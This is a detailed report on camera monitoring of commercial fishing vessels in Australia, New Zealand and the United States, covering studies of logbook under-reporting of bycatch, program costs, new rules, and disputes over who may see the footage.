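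The larger weakness is that the study had no control group. The camera rule took effect for the whole fleet at once, so there were no comparable full-time vessels without cameras. The data therefore can't distinguish the effect of the cameras from that of anything else that changed in mid-2015. AFMA was meeting with gillnet fishers at the time about the need to report dolphins and sea lions, and those meetings might have raised the reported numbers even without cameras. The study also can't separate the effect of being filmed from the effect of later getting a report on how the logbook compared with the video.

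Some evidence from outside the comparison suggests that better reporting was the main cause. Earlier studies had found large gaps between observers' records and logbooks in these fisheries. In one study, researchers estimated that longline skippers had left 23% to 28% of shortfin mako and porbeagle sharks out of their logbooks between 1998 and 2011. In an Australian sardine fishery, skippers had logged only 3.6% of the dolphin encirclements that observers recorded. When AFMA increased monitoring of gillnetters off South Australia, the fleet logged 27 dolphins in 2010/11, compared with 13 in the previous four years combined.

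Six months after cameras arrived in the gillnet fleet, managers told the industry that they would tolerate incomplete records of discards for the time being. For the first ten months, fishers were asked to log only the weight of discarded fish, not the number. Reports of most discards did not increase, but reports of dolphins and seals, which AFMA had said it cared about, increased more than tenfold. Because the pattern matches AFMA's priorities so closely, it probably reflects a change in reporting rather than a change in the ocean.

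Cameras alone may not be enough to change what fishers report. Emery and colleagues contrast their result with a pilot in Palau, where logbooks from longliners with and without cameras showed no significant difference in catch or discard rates. Nobody in Palau audited the logbooks at random or sent the skippers feedback. The two fleets differ in many other ways, so this only hints that the audit matters more than having a camera on board.

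Emery and colleagues work for the Australian agriculture department's research bureau, and AFMA staff commented on the manuscript. The researchers are more cautious than AFMA about the result. They conclude that the cameras and feedback probably changed reporting, particularly on the longliners, but that nobody can rule out other causes.

### Comparing logbook and video haul by haul

Logbooks can still be inaccurate after improving a great deal. In their second 2019 study, Emery and colleagues compared the logbook with the reviewer's count on about 740 longline hauls and 1,100 hauls from the gillnet, hook and trap sector, all from the first two years of cameras. The two records agreed closely on the target species that crews kept. They agreed less well on discards, and much less well in the gillnet sector, where a net can bring up several animals at once and the fleet has reported catching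 some 210 species, compared with about 90 for the longliners.

The totals for individual species show errors in both directions:

| Animals on the audited hauls | Logbook 2015/16 | Video 2015/16 | Logbook 2016/17 | Video 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillnet: gummy shark, kept | 17,763 | 17,342 | 36,442 | 36,994 |
| Gillnet: draughtboard sharks, discarded | 1,216 | 9,905 | 13,855 | 34,986 |
| Gillnet: Port Jackson shark, discarded | 621 | 4,157 | 4,334 | 8,111 |
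| Longline: blue shark, discarded | 662 | 170 | 1,716 | 655 |
| Longline: blue marlin, discarded | 123 | 18 | 93 | 17 |

In the first year, gillnet skippers logged only 12% as many discarded draughtboard sharks as the reviewers saw. The figure rose to 40% in the second year, after AFMA pressed the fleet to report its discards. Such errors can affect catch limits. Over the two years, reviewers counted about 31% more kept elephantfish than the skippers logged, and until 2018 AFMA used the logbook figures when calculating that species' catch limit.

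On the longliners, the camera footage was often a less complete record than the skippers' logbooks. Crews cut sharks and marlin off the line before they come into view, so the skippers logged far more of them than the reviewers could count. Some of the gap arose because reviewers put fish they could not identify in a general category, as they did with 76% of the discarded marlin, spearfish and sailfish. In the kept catch, skippers logged 924 rudderfish and 289 escolar, while reviewers counted four rudderfish and 1,417 escolar. Most of these were evidently the same fish recorded under different names.

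Longline skippers also logged more turtles, marine mammals and protected sharks than the reviewers found. The rise in reporting after 2015 is more impressive because skippers were logging animals that the audit would have missed. It is also fragile, because each feedback report shows a skipper what the reviewer counted. Emery and colleagues worry that skippers who notice how much the camera misses will lose their reason to report those animals. AFMA and the contractor fitted wide-angle cameras to some longliners in 2016/17, and agreement between skippers' and reviewers' counts of protected animals improved slightly. Emery and colleagues say more cameras may be unnecessary if skippers keep reporting these animals, but the video could not reveal whether they had stopped.

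The reviewers' counts are not fully independent of the logbooks. When a reviewer finds fewer fish of a species than the skipper logged, the contractor may go back over the footage to check the identification. This corrects mistakes, but it can also make the two records agree better than independent counts would. A second reviewer also watches about a tenth of the reviewed hauls, and the contractor reported very little bias between reviewers.

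*An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data* (Emery, Noriega and Parsa, 2023) later re-examined the gillnet, hook and trap sector. It again found that logbooks and camera data agreed closely for most of the kept catch and less closely for discards. Agreement also varied significantly between individual boats. Scientists therefore cannot correct the logbooks with a single factor for the whole fleet, because it would be wrong for many boats. The variation also strengthens the case for auditing every vessel, since a sample of boats could easily miss the worst record-keepers.

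### New rules in 2025 and 2026

AFMA reviewed the program in 2020, when its contract with Archipelago was running out and procurement rules prevented an extension. The government then put another A$10 million into the program, and AFMA decided to split up the single contract.

AFMA now reviews the footage itself. It has hired a software company, CVsionAI, to build a review program that can accept recordings from different makes of equipment. In September 2025 it also adopted type approval, under which it tests equipment against a technical standard and fishers choose among the approved systems. AFMA expects competition to lower prices and wants to be able to change suppliers without rebuilding the whole program. Vessels can keep their old Archipelago systems until they stop working.

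AFMA is also extending camera monitoring to prawn and fish trawlers. Cameras become mandatory in five more fisheries, including the Northern Prawn Fishery, between 1 July 2026 and 1 April 2027.

The change in who pays has caused the most friction. Tuna operators already had to buy their own cameras, but a levy on all license holders, including those who were not fishing, paid for maintenance. Under rules that AFMA proposed to start on 1 July 2026, each tuna longline operator would pay directly for installation and maintenance. AFMA's *TTMAC Out-of-Session, 19 June 2026 Meeting Record* (2026), from its tuna fisheries advisory committee, sets out the industry's objections and AFMA's replies.

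Industry members asked what the new arrangement would cost in total. AFMA replied that it could not give a reliable estimate because operators would now negotiate their own deals. It said hardware prices had already fallen since it opened the market, and argued that operators who pay for their own repairs have a reason to look after the equipment. Both points are plausible, but neither gives boat owners a figure to budget for, especially owners in remote ports with few technicians.

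Seven committee members sent comments on the new directions. Four, including AFMA's representative, supported them as they stood, and three industry members had concerns about parts of them. Members asked for clear rules on who owns the footage, how long AFMA keeps it and what else AFMA might use it for. AFMA said the new directions changed none of this. Others thought it unreasonable to require a working system at all times, because equipment can fail at sea through no fault of the crew. AFMA answered that this had been the rule since 2015 and that it would keep judging faults case by case. Some also asked for a formal review once the changes were in place, and AFMA promised continued consultation.

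### Queensland's trawlers: the price of covering a fleet

AFMA has not published a cost estimate for its new model, but the state of Queensland has a detailed estimate of what cameras would cost for its trawl fleet. Most of the fleet's 244 active vessels drag nets along the seabed for prawns and scallops, much of the time inside the Great Barrier Reef World Heritage Area. The federal government had made the fishery's export approval conditional on independent monitoring starting by 15 June 2026. In November 2025 the state decided to require cameras, and the Queensland Department of Primary Industries' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2025) gives the reasons.

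The decision followed an 18-month trial that ended in December 2024. Volunteers on 11 vessels tested five purpose-built camera systems and one ordinary security-camera system. Reviewers examined footage of crews sorting their catch on 266 occasions over 75 nights. They could easily see large protected animals, but had more trouble identifying small ones or judging whether an animal was alive when crews returned it to the sea. Counting all the bycatch looked feasible only on vessels that sort their catch on a conveyor, and in parts of the fishery where the bycatch is small and not too varied.

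The trial was also supposed to compare the cameras with observers, but national safety standards kept observers off the boats. The same standards helped rule out observers for the permanent program, since many vessels are not certified to carry one. Cost was another reason. The department estimated that checking 10% of the fishing for protected species would cost A$5.4 million a year with observers and A$1.6 million with cameras, excluding the cost of buying and installing the equipment. With everything included, the camera program averages about A$2.8 million a year over its first decade, but for much of that time only part of the fleet will have cameras. Cameras still look cheaper, but by less than the department's estimates suggest.

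The program will cost A$20.7 million over ten years in present value, with later spending discounted at 7% a year. The equipment for each vessel costs A$13,200, and installing it, coordinating the work and fixing early problems add A$12,000. The cameras need replacing every four years. The government will pay the A$12.4 million for the first six years, but nobody has yet decided who will pay the remaining A$8.3 million. If the industry paid it, the cost would be A$3,069 per license per year. The department thought businesses could afford this on average, but that it would probably threaten the survival of all but the most profitable quarter of them.

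Cameras will go on the roughly 165 boats that do 90% of the fishing, starting with the busiest, and reviewers will watch at least 10% of the footage. Covering the other 10% of the fishing would raise the cost by a third, from A$25.1 million to A$33.4 million in the department's first estimates, which assumed a four-year rollout. The increase is large because about 80 boats do that fishing, and a boat that fishes two weeks a year needs the same cameras as one that fishes all season.

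Environmental groups wanted cameras on every active vessel within two and a half years, with at least 20% of the footage reviewed. They argued that cameras improve reporting, and that boats without them will not see that improvement. The department accepted the risk, and plans to compare reports of protected animals from boats with and without cameras. The boats without cameras would provide the comparison group that the federal study lacked, but the comparison would be imperfect because those boats fish least. Electronic logbooks also become compulsory for the whole fleet during the rollout, which may change reporting too.

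Many fishers opposed the program. A form letter written for supporters of the industry called the idea of routine under-reporting unsubstantiated. The federal logbooks are evidence of it, but they come from longliners and gillnetters, not trawlers.

Whether the program is worth its cost depends on how the department counts the benefits. It first counted the profit left to the fishery after all costs, which put the benefits at A$5.8 million and the program's net loss at A$14.9 million. It then counted the total value of the catch that would be at risk if the fleet lost its export approval and its access to the reef. That gives benefits of A$454 million, but it treats all sales as gain and assumes that the fleet would lose those grounds entirely without cameras. The first figure is the sounder measure of economic benefit, although neither includes the value of the protected animals themselves.

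Queensland had already put cameras on much smaller boats. In 2024 it issued wearable cameras, of a kind police use, to 28 license holders in an inshore gillnet fishery with 45 boats. The fishers upload the footage over their home internet. State reviewers check every protected animal a fisher reports, plus a random 10% of each fisher's monthly effort.

### Who controls the footage

AFMA's cameras record no sound and point only at work areas. The agency deletes footage after six months unless it needs the recording for management, science or compliance, according to its *Electronic Monitoring Summary Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), published in September. It had to obtain an exemption from the federal archives law to delete footage this early. AFMA keeps the counts that reviewers extract from the video for longer, and it keeps the log of who opened each file for 20 years. Early deletion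 protects crews, but if scientists discover after a year that reviewers have been confusing two species, they can no longer check the footage.

Since 2019, regulations have allowed AFMA to give license holders access to their own footage, so an operator who disputes an audit can ask to see what the reviewer saw. At AFMA, only authorized staff may watch the footage. AFMA may use software to help them, but the software is not meant to replace their decisions. AFMA can share footage with the federal police, other government agencies and approved researchers, but prefers to share the extracted data. It does not publish footage or send it overseas unless the law requires or authorizes it. Some law-enforcement agencies can compel AFMA to hand over footage, so it cannot promise crews that the footage will be used only for fisheries purposes.

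Footage can also be used as evidence in court, and AFMA then keeps it for as long as the law requires. For 2025, AFMA reported one completed prosecution in its domestic fisheries, three infringement notices and several warnings. It did not say whether any of these cases relied on video, so it is hard to judge how much the threat of prosecution adds to the effect of the audit and feedback.

AFMA is a federal agency, so people with no connection to the fishery can request the recordings under Australia's Freedom of Information Act. The Act has exemptions for some personal and business information, but AFMA does not explain in its privacy assessment how it would decide a request for footage.

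Fishers told the Queensland Department of Primary Industries that many of them live aboard their boats, sometimes with children, and that they feared outsiders would use the recordings against them. They asked to own the footage and to have faces blurred and recordings deleted after a fixed period, such as 90 days. They also wanted an exemption from the state's Right to Information Act, like one proposed in New Zealand.

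The state granted only part of what the fishers wanted. Footage from a compulsory program is a government record under Queensland law, so fishers will not own it, but they can get access for purposes such as certifying their catch as sustainable. The state will keep footage for at least 90 days, whereas fishers had suggested 90 days as the maximum. It refused the exemption, arguing that secrecy would undermine public trust in the program and set a precedent for other government records. Officials will instead assess each request separately, consult the people affected, and remove or withhold personal and commercially sensitive material where necessary.

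## New Zealand: a national camera mandate and the dispute over who may see the footage

New Zealand's government wanted to exempt camera footage from public requests, and Queensland's fishers took the idea from there. By then New Zealand was installing cameras across its inshore fleet, and skippers were reporting far more dolphins, albatrosses and discarded fish than before.

### From voluntary trials to a national rollout

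The demand for cameras grew out of a scandal over dumped fish. According to *Fisheries Management in New Zealand*, by the recreational fishing body NZ Sport Fishing, leaked reports from the fisheries ministry's compliance staff described widespread dumping and misreporting. In 2016 Michael Heron, a senior lawyer, reported on the illegal activity and on officials' inadequate response to it. Volunteers on snapper trawlers were already testing cameras that year, and in 2017 the government issued regulations requiring cameras from October 2018.

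The national rollout of on-board cameras was delayed until August 2023. Dan Bolger, a deputy director-general at Fisheries New Zealand, the fisheries branch of the Ministry for Primary Industries, explained the delays to the minister in *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (2024). In 2019 the government switched to a staged approach, starting with trawlers and set-netters (gillnetters) in the habitat of the critically endangered Māui dolphin. In 2022 it settled on up to 300 inshore vessels. The telecommunications company Spark, which supplies the system, then missed the first deadlines. The last groups of vessels had to start filming on 28 May 2025, according to the ministry's *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels*.

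By July 2025, 218 vessels had cameras, about a quarter of the 856 registered to fish commercially. Both figures come from the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement* on its plans to reform fisheries law. The total fell short of 300 mainly because some boats gave up the fishing methods that require cameras. For example, some lobster boats stopped using set nets.

The requirement leaves out trawlers longer than 32 meters, trawlers that target scampi, set-netters shorter than 8 meters, and boats that use only other gear, such as lobster pots or trolling lines. Vessels with cameras take about 85% of the inshore finfish catch, but in 2022/23 the class of vessel that now carries cameras took about 20% of the total catch. Deepwater vessels, which the requirement does not cover, land about three-quarters of all the wild fish caught in New Zealand.

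In New Zealand, the government owns the camera equipment and Spark maintains it, whereas Australian tuna operators buy their own. Each vessel has two to four cameras, which send footage over the mobile network to dedicated cloud storage. Software matches the footage to the skipper's electronic logbook, and government reviewers compare the two for a sample of hauls. They had reviewed about 30% of recorded fishing events by February 2024. In the year to June 2025, they reviewed about 27% of the footage, from more than 37,000 events, according to *The value add of cameras*, an article by Seafood New Zealand, the industry's main lobby group.

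Bolger expected the program to cost about NZ$15.3 million a year from 2025/26, or NZ$60,000 for each of the 255 vessels then planned. Storing and reviewing the footage would each cost about NZ$2.6 million. Observers on the same fleet had cost up to NZ$5 million a year, but in small-vessel inshore fisheries they often watched less than 5% of the fishing. Very roughly, then, each percentage point of fishing examined costs half as much with cameras as with observers. In *Cost recovery proposals for on-board cameras* (2025), the ministry proposed charging quota owners for the equipment, the review and some enforcement work from October 2026.

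The ministry has since cut observer coverage substantially in the fleets with cameras and has lost biological samples as a result. The *Port based audit and species retention programme*, a pilot from early 2025, tested whether staff in port could replace these samples by collecting dead seabirds and corals that crews brought back.

### The snapper longline trial

An earlier voluntary trial is better evidence of cameras' effect on reporting than Australia's before-and-after comparison, because similar vessels without cameras were fishing at the same time. Nine longliners fishing for snapper off the north-east coast took part from October 2016. The area is a feeding ground for the black petrel, the seabird most at risk from New Zealand's commercial fisheries.

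*Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial* (Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham, 2020) compares skippers' reports from the first two years of the trial with those from the previous seven. The table gives the number of seabirds that skippers reported per 1,000 hooks.

| Vessels | Observer aboard? | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the camera trial | No | 0.0044 | 0.0089 |
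| Not in the trial | No | 0.0023 | 0.0015 |
| In the camera trial | Yes | 0.0106 | 0.0098 |
| Not in the trial | Yes | 0.0760 | 0.0097 |

On trips without an observer, reports of birds doubled on the trial vessels and fell by a third on the others. If reports from the trial vessels would also have fallen by a third without the cameras, the cameras roughly tripled them. But the size of that fall is uncertain, because the other vessels reported only 18 birds on such trips during those two years.

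Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham used a statistical model to separate the effect of the cameras from other influences. In simplified form:

expected birds reported = hooks × exp(monitoring + season + year + vessel + area)

The monitoring term takes one of three values, depending on whether the vessel had a camera, an observer or neither. The season term accounts for the months when the birds migrate away, and the vessel term accounts for boats that consistently report more birds than others. More than 99% of longline sets had no reported seabird captures, while a few had several. The model therefore uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows captures to cluster more than they would by chance.

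In data from the trial vessels alone, cameras multiplied reports by an estimated 1.6 (95% interval 0.9 to 2.9). With the whole fleet included, the estimate rose to 2.2 (interval 1.4 to 3.8), and the model's estimated probability that cameras had increased reporting was 99.9%.

The trial used volunteer vessels, which the organizers had picked partly because they fished where black petrels are common. Their skippers already reported about twice as many birds per hook as others did, so the cameras' effect may have looked smaller than it would across the fleet. Before the trial, reports were about 1.7 times as high with an observer aboard on the vessels that later took part, but nearly 13 times as high on the rest. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 4 to 42, but it suggests that the other skippers had been leaving out more birds when no observer was aboard.

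Five trial vessels also fished for bluenose, a deeper-water fish. On trips without an observer, their skippers reported catching no seabirds on 3.1 million hooks before the trial and 26 on about 0.7 million hooks during it. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham considered these numbers too small and erratic to model, but it is hard to believe that the vessels caught no birds in the earlier years.

In *Comparing results of black petrel capture interactions with bottom longlines* (2023), Meyer and Hickcox later checked reports from longline skippers in the same waters against a modelled estimate of black petrel captures. They based the estimate on fishing that observers or video reviewers had examined. Skippers' reports matched it reasonably well when the vessel had a camera, even if nobody had watched the footage. When there was neither a camera nor an observer, the reports fell short of the estimate,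 although the model probably overestimates captures.

Video reviewers miss some birds too. In an earlier test that Meyer and Hickcox describe, researchers put dummy birds woven from flax on longlines. Reviewers could detect 89% of them in the footage, and 94% after watching it several times.

### What the wider fleet reported

The national rollout produced larger increases. The table compares what vessels reported once they had cameras with what they reported from 2018 until the cameras were installed. The February figures come from Bolger's briefing, when 123 vessels had cameras, and the April figures from RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024), when 127 did.

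| Fishers' own reports | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times as many | More than 3 times as many |
| Number of fish species in the catch | Up 25% | Up 34% |
| Volume of discarded fish | Up 30% | Up 46% |

These are fishers' own reports, not counts from the video. They show that skippers began recording more, but not how many animals the vessels caught.

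The multiple by which reported dolphin captures had risen nearly tripled in about two months, while only four more vessels got cameras. Dolphin captures are reported so rarely that a few can change the multiple greatly, and the first months of filming covered only part of a year. By April 2025 the multiple was 6.1, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. This rise of about sixfold is better established than the earlier figures because it is based on much more fishing.

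Some increases in reported discards are too large for changes in the sea to explain. Set-netters with cameras reported discarding an average of 1.3 kilograms of snapper each time they fished, about 250 times the earlier average of roughly five grams. Trawlers reported discarding nearly 13 times as much snapper and 9.5 times as much kingfish as before.

Industry leaders, officials and conservation groups mostly attributed the increases to better reporting. Jeremy Helson, chief executive of Seafood New Zealand, told RNZ that fishers were probably being more vigilant, though he also mentioned seasonal variation. Bolger said the ministry had expected the rise and that other countries had seen the same. Greenpeace called the figures evidence of "mass under-reporting". Chelsea McGaw of the conservation group Forest & Bird later said that fishers were not necessarily catching more animals than before.

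If vessels reported more captures because of greater vigilance, they had been under-reporting before. Assuming they caught dolphins at the same rate throughout, a sixfold rise in reported captures would mean that skippers had previously left out about five of every six. The figures cannot show whether they did so deliberately. The ministry compared the vessels only with their own past reports. It could have made a stronger case by comparing the first vessels to get cameras with vessels still waiting for them.

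The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026), which covers New Zealand's tuna fisheries, compares skippers' reports with video. Skippers had reported 97% of the protected-species captures that reviewers found in 2025. Cameras monitored 92% of the hooks in the tuna longline fleet, which had shrunk to 16 vessels. The 97% match is encouraging, but it excludes any animals the cameras missed. Seafood New Zealand also says that reviewers concentrate on trips involving protected species. If they choose some of those trips because the skipper reported a capture, the match will be higher than it would be in a random sample.

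In 2025, fishing vessels killed eight Hector's dolphins, an endangered species found only in New Zealand. One of the eight appeared on camera footage but the skipper had not reported it, and the case led to a fine, according to the summary *Fisheries New Zealand reports second-highest levels of Hector's dolphin bycatch*.

### New rules for seabirds and discards

Since 1 October 2024, tuna and swordfish longliners in New Zealand waters have had to follow stricter rules to protect seabirds. They must either fit every hook with a device that shields it from birds or combine three measures: setting lines at night, adding weights so the hooks sink faster, and towing streamers that scare birds away. These rules match the recommendations of an international agreement on albatrosses and petrels, so they did not depend on the camera data. But cameras can help check whether crews follow them, one of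 the benefits the government expected when it approved the rollout.

Fisheries New Zealand was also using the new reports in day-to-day management by early 2024. It was testing a daily summary of seabird captures for longliners off the South Island's east coast, so skippers could avoid places where others had caught birds. For Hector's dolphins, it was using a camera-verified limit on deaths instead of broad fishing closures. The limit lets boats keep fishing where they catch few dolphins, but it gives skippers a reason to leave a dolphin out of the logbook, because each reported death brings the fleet closer to the limit.

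The government also wanted to relax its discard rules because of the cameras. New Zealand requires fishers to land most species under quota. Under a policy called monitored returns, vessels with cameras or observers could return more of these fish to the sea but would have to count them against quota. This would include some fish that they could previously discard without using quota. Vessels without monitoring would have to bring more unwanted fish ashore.

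Monitored returns would therefore depend heavily on accurate monitoring. A skipper could save quota by hiding a discard, and reviewers would probably watch only about a quarter to a third of the footage. The policy needed a law change, which the government put in the same bill as its restrictions on footage. In June 2026 the ministry separately began consulting on simpler codes for reporting fish returned to the sea.

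### Who may see the footage

Because the ministry holds the recordings, anyone can ask for them under the Official Information Act. The Act requires public agencies to release information unless they have a good reason to withhold it, and the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, reviews complaints about refusals.

The ministry already has wide grounds for refusing to release footage. In *Ombudsman's comments on Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026), Chief Ombudsman John Allen lists privacy, commercial harm, and the risk that release would discourage people from supplying similar information. The ministry must weigh each of these against the public interest, but it can withhold footage to protect an investigation or prosecution without doing so. It usually offers a written summary, and it may release still photographs or let the requester watch the footage at its office. By July 2025 it had answered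 only 18 requests. The Ombudsman has never had to recommend releasing a full recording.

Shane Jones, minister for oceans and fisheries and a former chair of the fishing company Sealord, wanted to exempt all footage from the Official Information Act. By February 2024 he was asking officials about a precedent, a law that exempts the national livestock tracing system's data. A year later he said he did not want footage to reach people campaigning against the industry, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cutting fishing footage from OIA reach mooted*.

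Parliament received the resulting Fisheries Amendment Bill in March 2026. It would permanently exempt camera footage from the Act and forbid the ministry's chief executive from disclosing it except in limited cases, mainly to enforce the law or to give vessel owners and operators their own footage. The ministry could set conditions on how recipients used the footage, and anyone who broke them could be fined up to NZ$50,000.

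Supporters of the exemption argue partly that it would protect crew privacy. Many fishers live aboard for months each year, and Craig Ellison, then acting head of the fishing company Sanford, objected to "a state surveillance system" in their workplace. Footage can also show competitors where a vessel fishes and how it arranges its gear. Bolger acknowledged that people could use even footage of lawful fishing to damage a company's reputation. The Act already lets the ministry withhold footage on privacy and commercial grounds, but officials decide each case, and an exemption would give fishers certainty.

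A more serious argument against releasing footage is that skippers may stop reporting accidental dolphin deaths if they expect the recordings to appear on the evening news. The ministry cannot watch everything, so it depends on skippers to identify the hauls that matter. Allen accepts that routine release could discourage reporting. However, reports of dolphins rose about sixfold while the footage was open to requests. That weakens the case for a total ban on release, though it doesn't show how skippers would react if the ministry regularly published recordings, which it has not done.

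Opponents argue that the exemption would protect the ministry as well as the crews. If people outside government cannot request the footage, they cannot check whether the ministry's summary of an incident is accurate. Allen warned that the bill would hide the worst regulatory failures, since those are the cases where the public interest might justify full release. The Heron report lends some support to this argument, because the public learned of officials' earlier inaction on dumping only after someone leaked internal documents.

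Allen called the exemption "unnecessary and excessive". He compared it with secrecy powers in banking, financial markets and aviation law, which all expire after a set period or when an investigation ends. As an alternative, he offered to publish guidance for fishers and suggested making any conditions on released footage legally enforceable. The bill would remove his office's power to review refusals, so the office has a stake in the outcome. But the New Zealand Law Society, in its submission *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026), also opposed a blanket exemption and argued that so few requests could hardly overburden the ministry.

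The ministry conceded in its impact statement that the exemption would slightly reduce transparency. It promised to keep publishing other information about fisheries and expected to spend more on doing so because the public could no longer request the footage.

### The bill after the 2026 election

Footage was only one part of a wide-ranging bill, and many voters opposed the bill for other reasons. *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election* (MacManus, 2026) reports that recreational fishers campaigned mainly against provisions that would affect fish stocks, including one that would let commercial fishers sell undersized snapper. The National and ACT parties, which governed in coalition with Jones's New Zealand First, withdrew their support. In June a parliamentary committee learned that the bill would not go further before the election, as Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force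 through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) reports, but New Zealand First did not abandon it.

A month after the 7 November election, National was still negotiating with ACT, New Zealand First and a new party called Opportunity, according to The News International's *NZ announces PM Luxon as acting finance minister* (2026). New Zealand First might try to revive the bill, while Opportunity had made phasing out bottom trawling a condition of joining a government. As of 6 December 2026 the exemption had not become law, so the public could still request camera footage under the Official Information Act.

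## United States: what camera programs cost and who pays

US policy generally expects fishing businesses to pay for monitoring at sea, although the federal government has often paid instead. In *Electronic Monitoring*, an overview from about 2017, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says that by far the most discussed problem with camera monitoring is how its cost compares with that of observers, and who pays. In New Zealand, the government bought the cameras for the inshore fleet and only later proposed to charge the industry for them.

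### The main programs

NOAA Fisheries, the branch of NOAA that manages fishing in federal waters, uses cameras for different purposes in different fleets.

| Fleet | Main use of the video | Start | People still monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic longliners | Tracking bluefin tuna caught by accident | 2015 | Observers on a sample of trips |
| West Coast whiting trawlers | Confirming that crews keep their catch | Trials by 2015, with regular use planned by 2019 | Observers on vessels without cameras |
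| Alaska longline and pot boats | Counting the catch | 2018 | Observers on vessels outside the camera pool |
| Alaska pollock trawlers | Confirming that crews keep their catch | Trials by 2021, regular program from 2025 | Observers at processing plants |
| New England groundfish vessels | Auditing logbooks | In regular use by 2022 | Monitors on vessels that do not choose cameras, and federal observers on some trips |

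Pollock and whiting, also known as hake, come aboard in bulk, which suits maximized retention. Vessels in both fleets tried cameras under exempted fishing permits, which allow otherwise prohibited methods. *A Comparative Cost Study for the West Coast Groundfish Trawl Catch Share* (Brannan, 2023) used fishing activity from the 2021 pollock trial to compare the costs of cameras and observers.

Since 3 April 2026, Atlantic longliners that fish in certain zones have had to pay for electronic monitoring, according to a digest of federal notices in PolicyRisk's *Fishery Council to Webinar on Monkfish Stock Strategies*.

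New England's groundfish fleet catches about $40 million worth of cod, haddock, flounder and similar fish a year. Nearly all of that catch comes from sectors, which are groups of permit holders who share a yearly quota. A sector vessel must carry either cameras or an at-sea monitor, who does a narrower version of an observer's job. In April 2022 the government approved a target of putting monitors on 100% of sector trips (Associated Press, *Feds boost New England fishing monitoring coverage to 100%*, 2022). Until then, the target was much lower, and the government recalculated it each year.

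Coverage by human monitors still depends on the federal budget. For the fishing year that began in May 2026, the preliminary target was again 100%, but NOAA Fisheries said it would announce the final level only after Congress approved the year's spending plan for monitors. The notice, *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery* (Federal Register, 2026), requires vessels that choose cameras to run them on every groundfish trip. A budget cut could therefore leave some trips without a monitor, but vessels with cameras would still have to record every groundfish trip.

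Thirteen of the 15 sectors have approved plans for auditing logbooks with cameras, and eleven also have plans for maximized retention. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute reviewed the video in the first year of the maximized retention program, from August 2018. NOAA Fisheries has not run that program since 2023 and will not enroll vessels in it in 2026.

### The 2015 comparison of cameras and people

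In 2015 NOAA Fisheries published cost comparisons for two hypothetical fleets, with opposite results. *A Preliminary Cost Comparison of At Sea Monitoring and Electronic Monitoring* estimated that cameras would cost nearly twice as much as human monitors in a New England groundfish sector with 20 vessels making 2,000 trips a year. *A Cost Comparison of At-Sea Observers and Electronic Monitoring* estimated that cameras would cost less than a third as much as observers on nine trawlers that catch herring and mackerel.

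| | Groundfish | Herring and mackerel |
|---|---|---|
| Days at sea per year | 2,834 | 1,450 |
| Share of days with a monitor or observer | 18% | 100% |
| Cost per day with a monitor or observer | $1,240 | $1,396 |
| Cost of cameras per day at sea | $424 | $423 |
| Yearly cost of monitors or observers | $632,400 | $2,023,994 |
| Yearly cost of cameras | $1,201,167 | $612,686 |

The results for the herring and groundfish fleets differed mainly because the groundfish comparison was between cameras on every trip and monitors on fewer than a fifth of trips. At the same daily rate, monitors on every groundfish trip would have cost about $3.5 million, nearly three times as much as the cameras. The total would have been about $2.3 million even if the government's own costs had not risen with coverage. NOAA Fisheries attributed the savings in the herring fleet largely to easier review, because reviewers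 only had to spot discards, but cameras cost almost exactly the same per day in both fleets.

The yearly figures leave out the cost of setting up the camera programs, which was $1.7 million for the groundfish sector and $466,000 for the herring fleet. The government had already paid to set up its observer programs. The herring fleet would also need samplers in port to identify the landed catch, at $359 per day at sea. That raises the cost of cameras to $782 per day at sea, which is 56% of the cost of observers.

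NOAA Fisheries described both sets of figures as a starting point. Camera companies supplied much of the data, and the groundfish estimates average the companies' very different assumptions about repairs, storage and management.

### Where the money goes

The groundfish comparison gives the most detailed cost breakdown. The table shows the annual cost per vessel, with equipment and installation spread over five years.

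| Component | Cost per vessel per year |
|---|---|
| Cameras, sensors, control box and drives | $1,781 |
| Installation | $478 |
| Spare parts and software licenses | $1,303 |
| Servicing and weekly collection of hard drives | $6,995 |
| Video review | $26,589 |
| Reports to the agency, sector and skipper | $2,954 |
| Storage | $3,283 |
| Company management | $9,494 |
| NOAA Fisheries' oversight | $9,440 |
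| Total | $62,317 |

Video review accounts for 43% of the total cost, and equipment and installation for less than 4%, so cheaper cameras would save little. The companies did not price the better deck lighting, stronger power supply or new discard chute that some vessels would also need.

Sending data ashore is expensive if a technician has to visit every vessel each week to collect a drive, as NOAA Fisheries (also called NMFS) assumed here. Atlantic longline skippers mail their drives instead. NMFS (2015) estimated that submitting a drive cost $3 per trip for West Coast whiting trawlers that deliver to shore. Uploading was not yet practical in 2015 because the footage from one trip could take a day or two to send over an ordinary connection.

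Costs are divided very differently in the whiting estimates. Monitoring a trip that delivered to shore cost $432: $135 for servicing, $125 for storage, $86 for review, $82 for administration and $3 for the drive. Review was cheap even though someone watched all of the video. Vessels that delivered to processing ships at sea made much longer trips, averaging 13 days, and storage accounted for 52% of the $3,325 cost per trip.

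Camera programs also have to check the video reviewers' work. In a companion estimate for the whiting fleet, NMFS (2015) included the cost of the agency storing half of the video and reviewing it again. This added $136 per shore-based trip, or 28% of the cost without the check.

### How much video people have to watch

The 20 groundfish vessels would produce about 168 terabytes of data a year, or 84 gigabytes per trip. At the file sizes the companies quoted, each trip's data would equal 40 to 140 hours of footage from a single camera.

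A trip usually has three to five hauls. A reviewer would count and measure the discards from one of them, and from the others if the logbook failed the audit. NOAA Fisheries assumed that 5% of trips would fail once crews had learned the routine. A reviewer would also watch the remaining footage from every trip at high speed, to check that the crew did not throw fish overboard on the way home.

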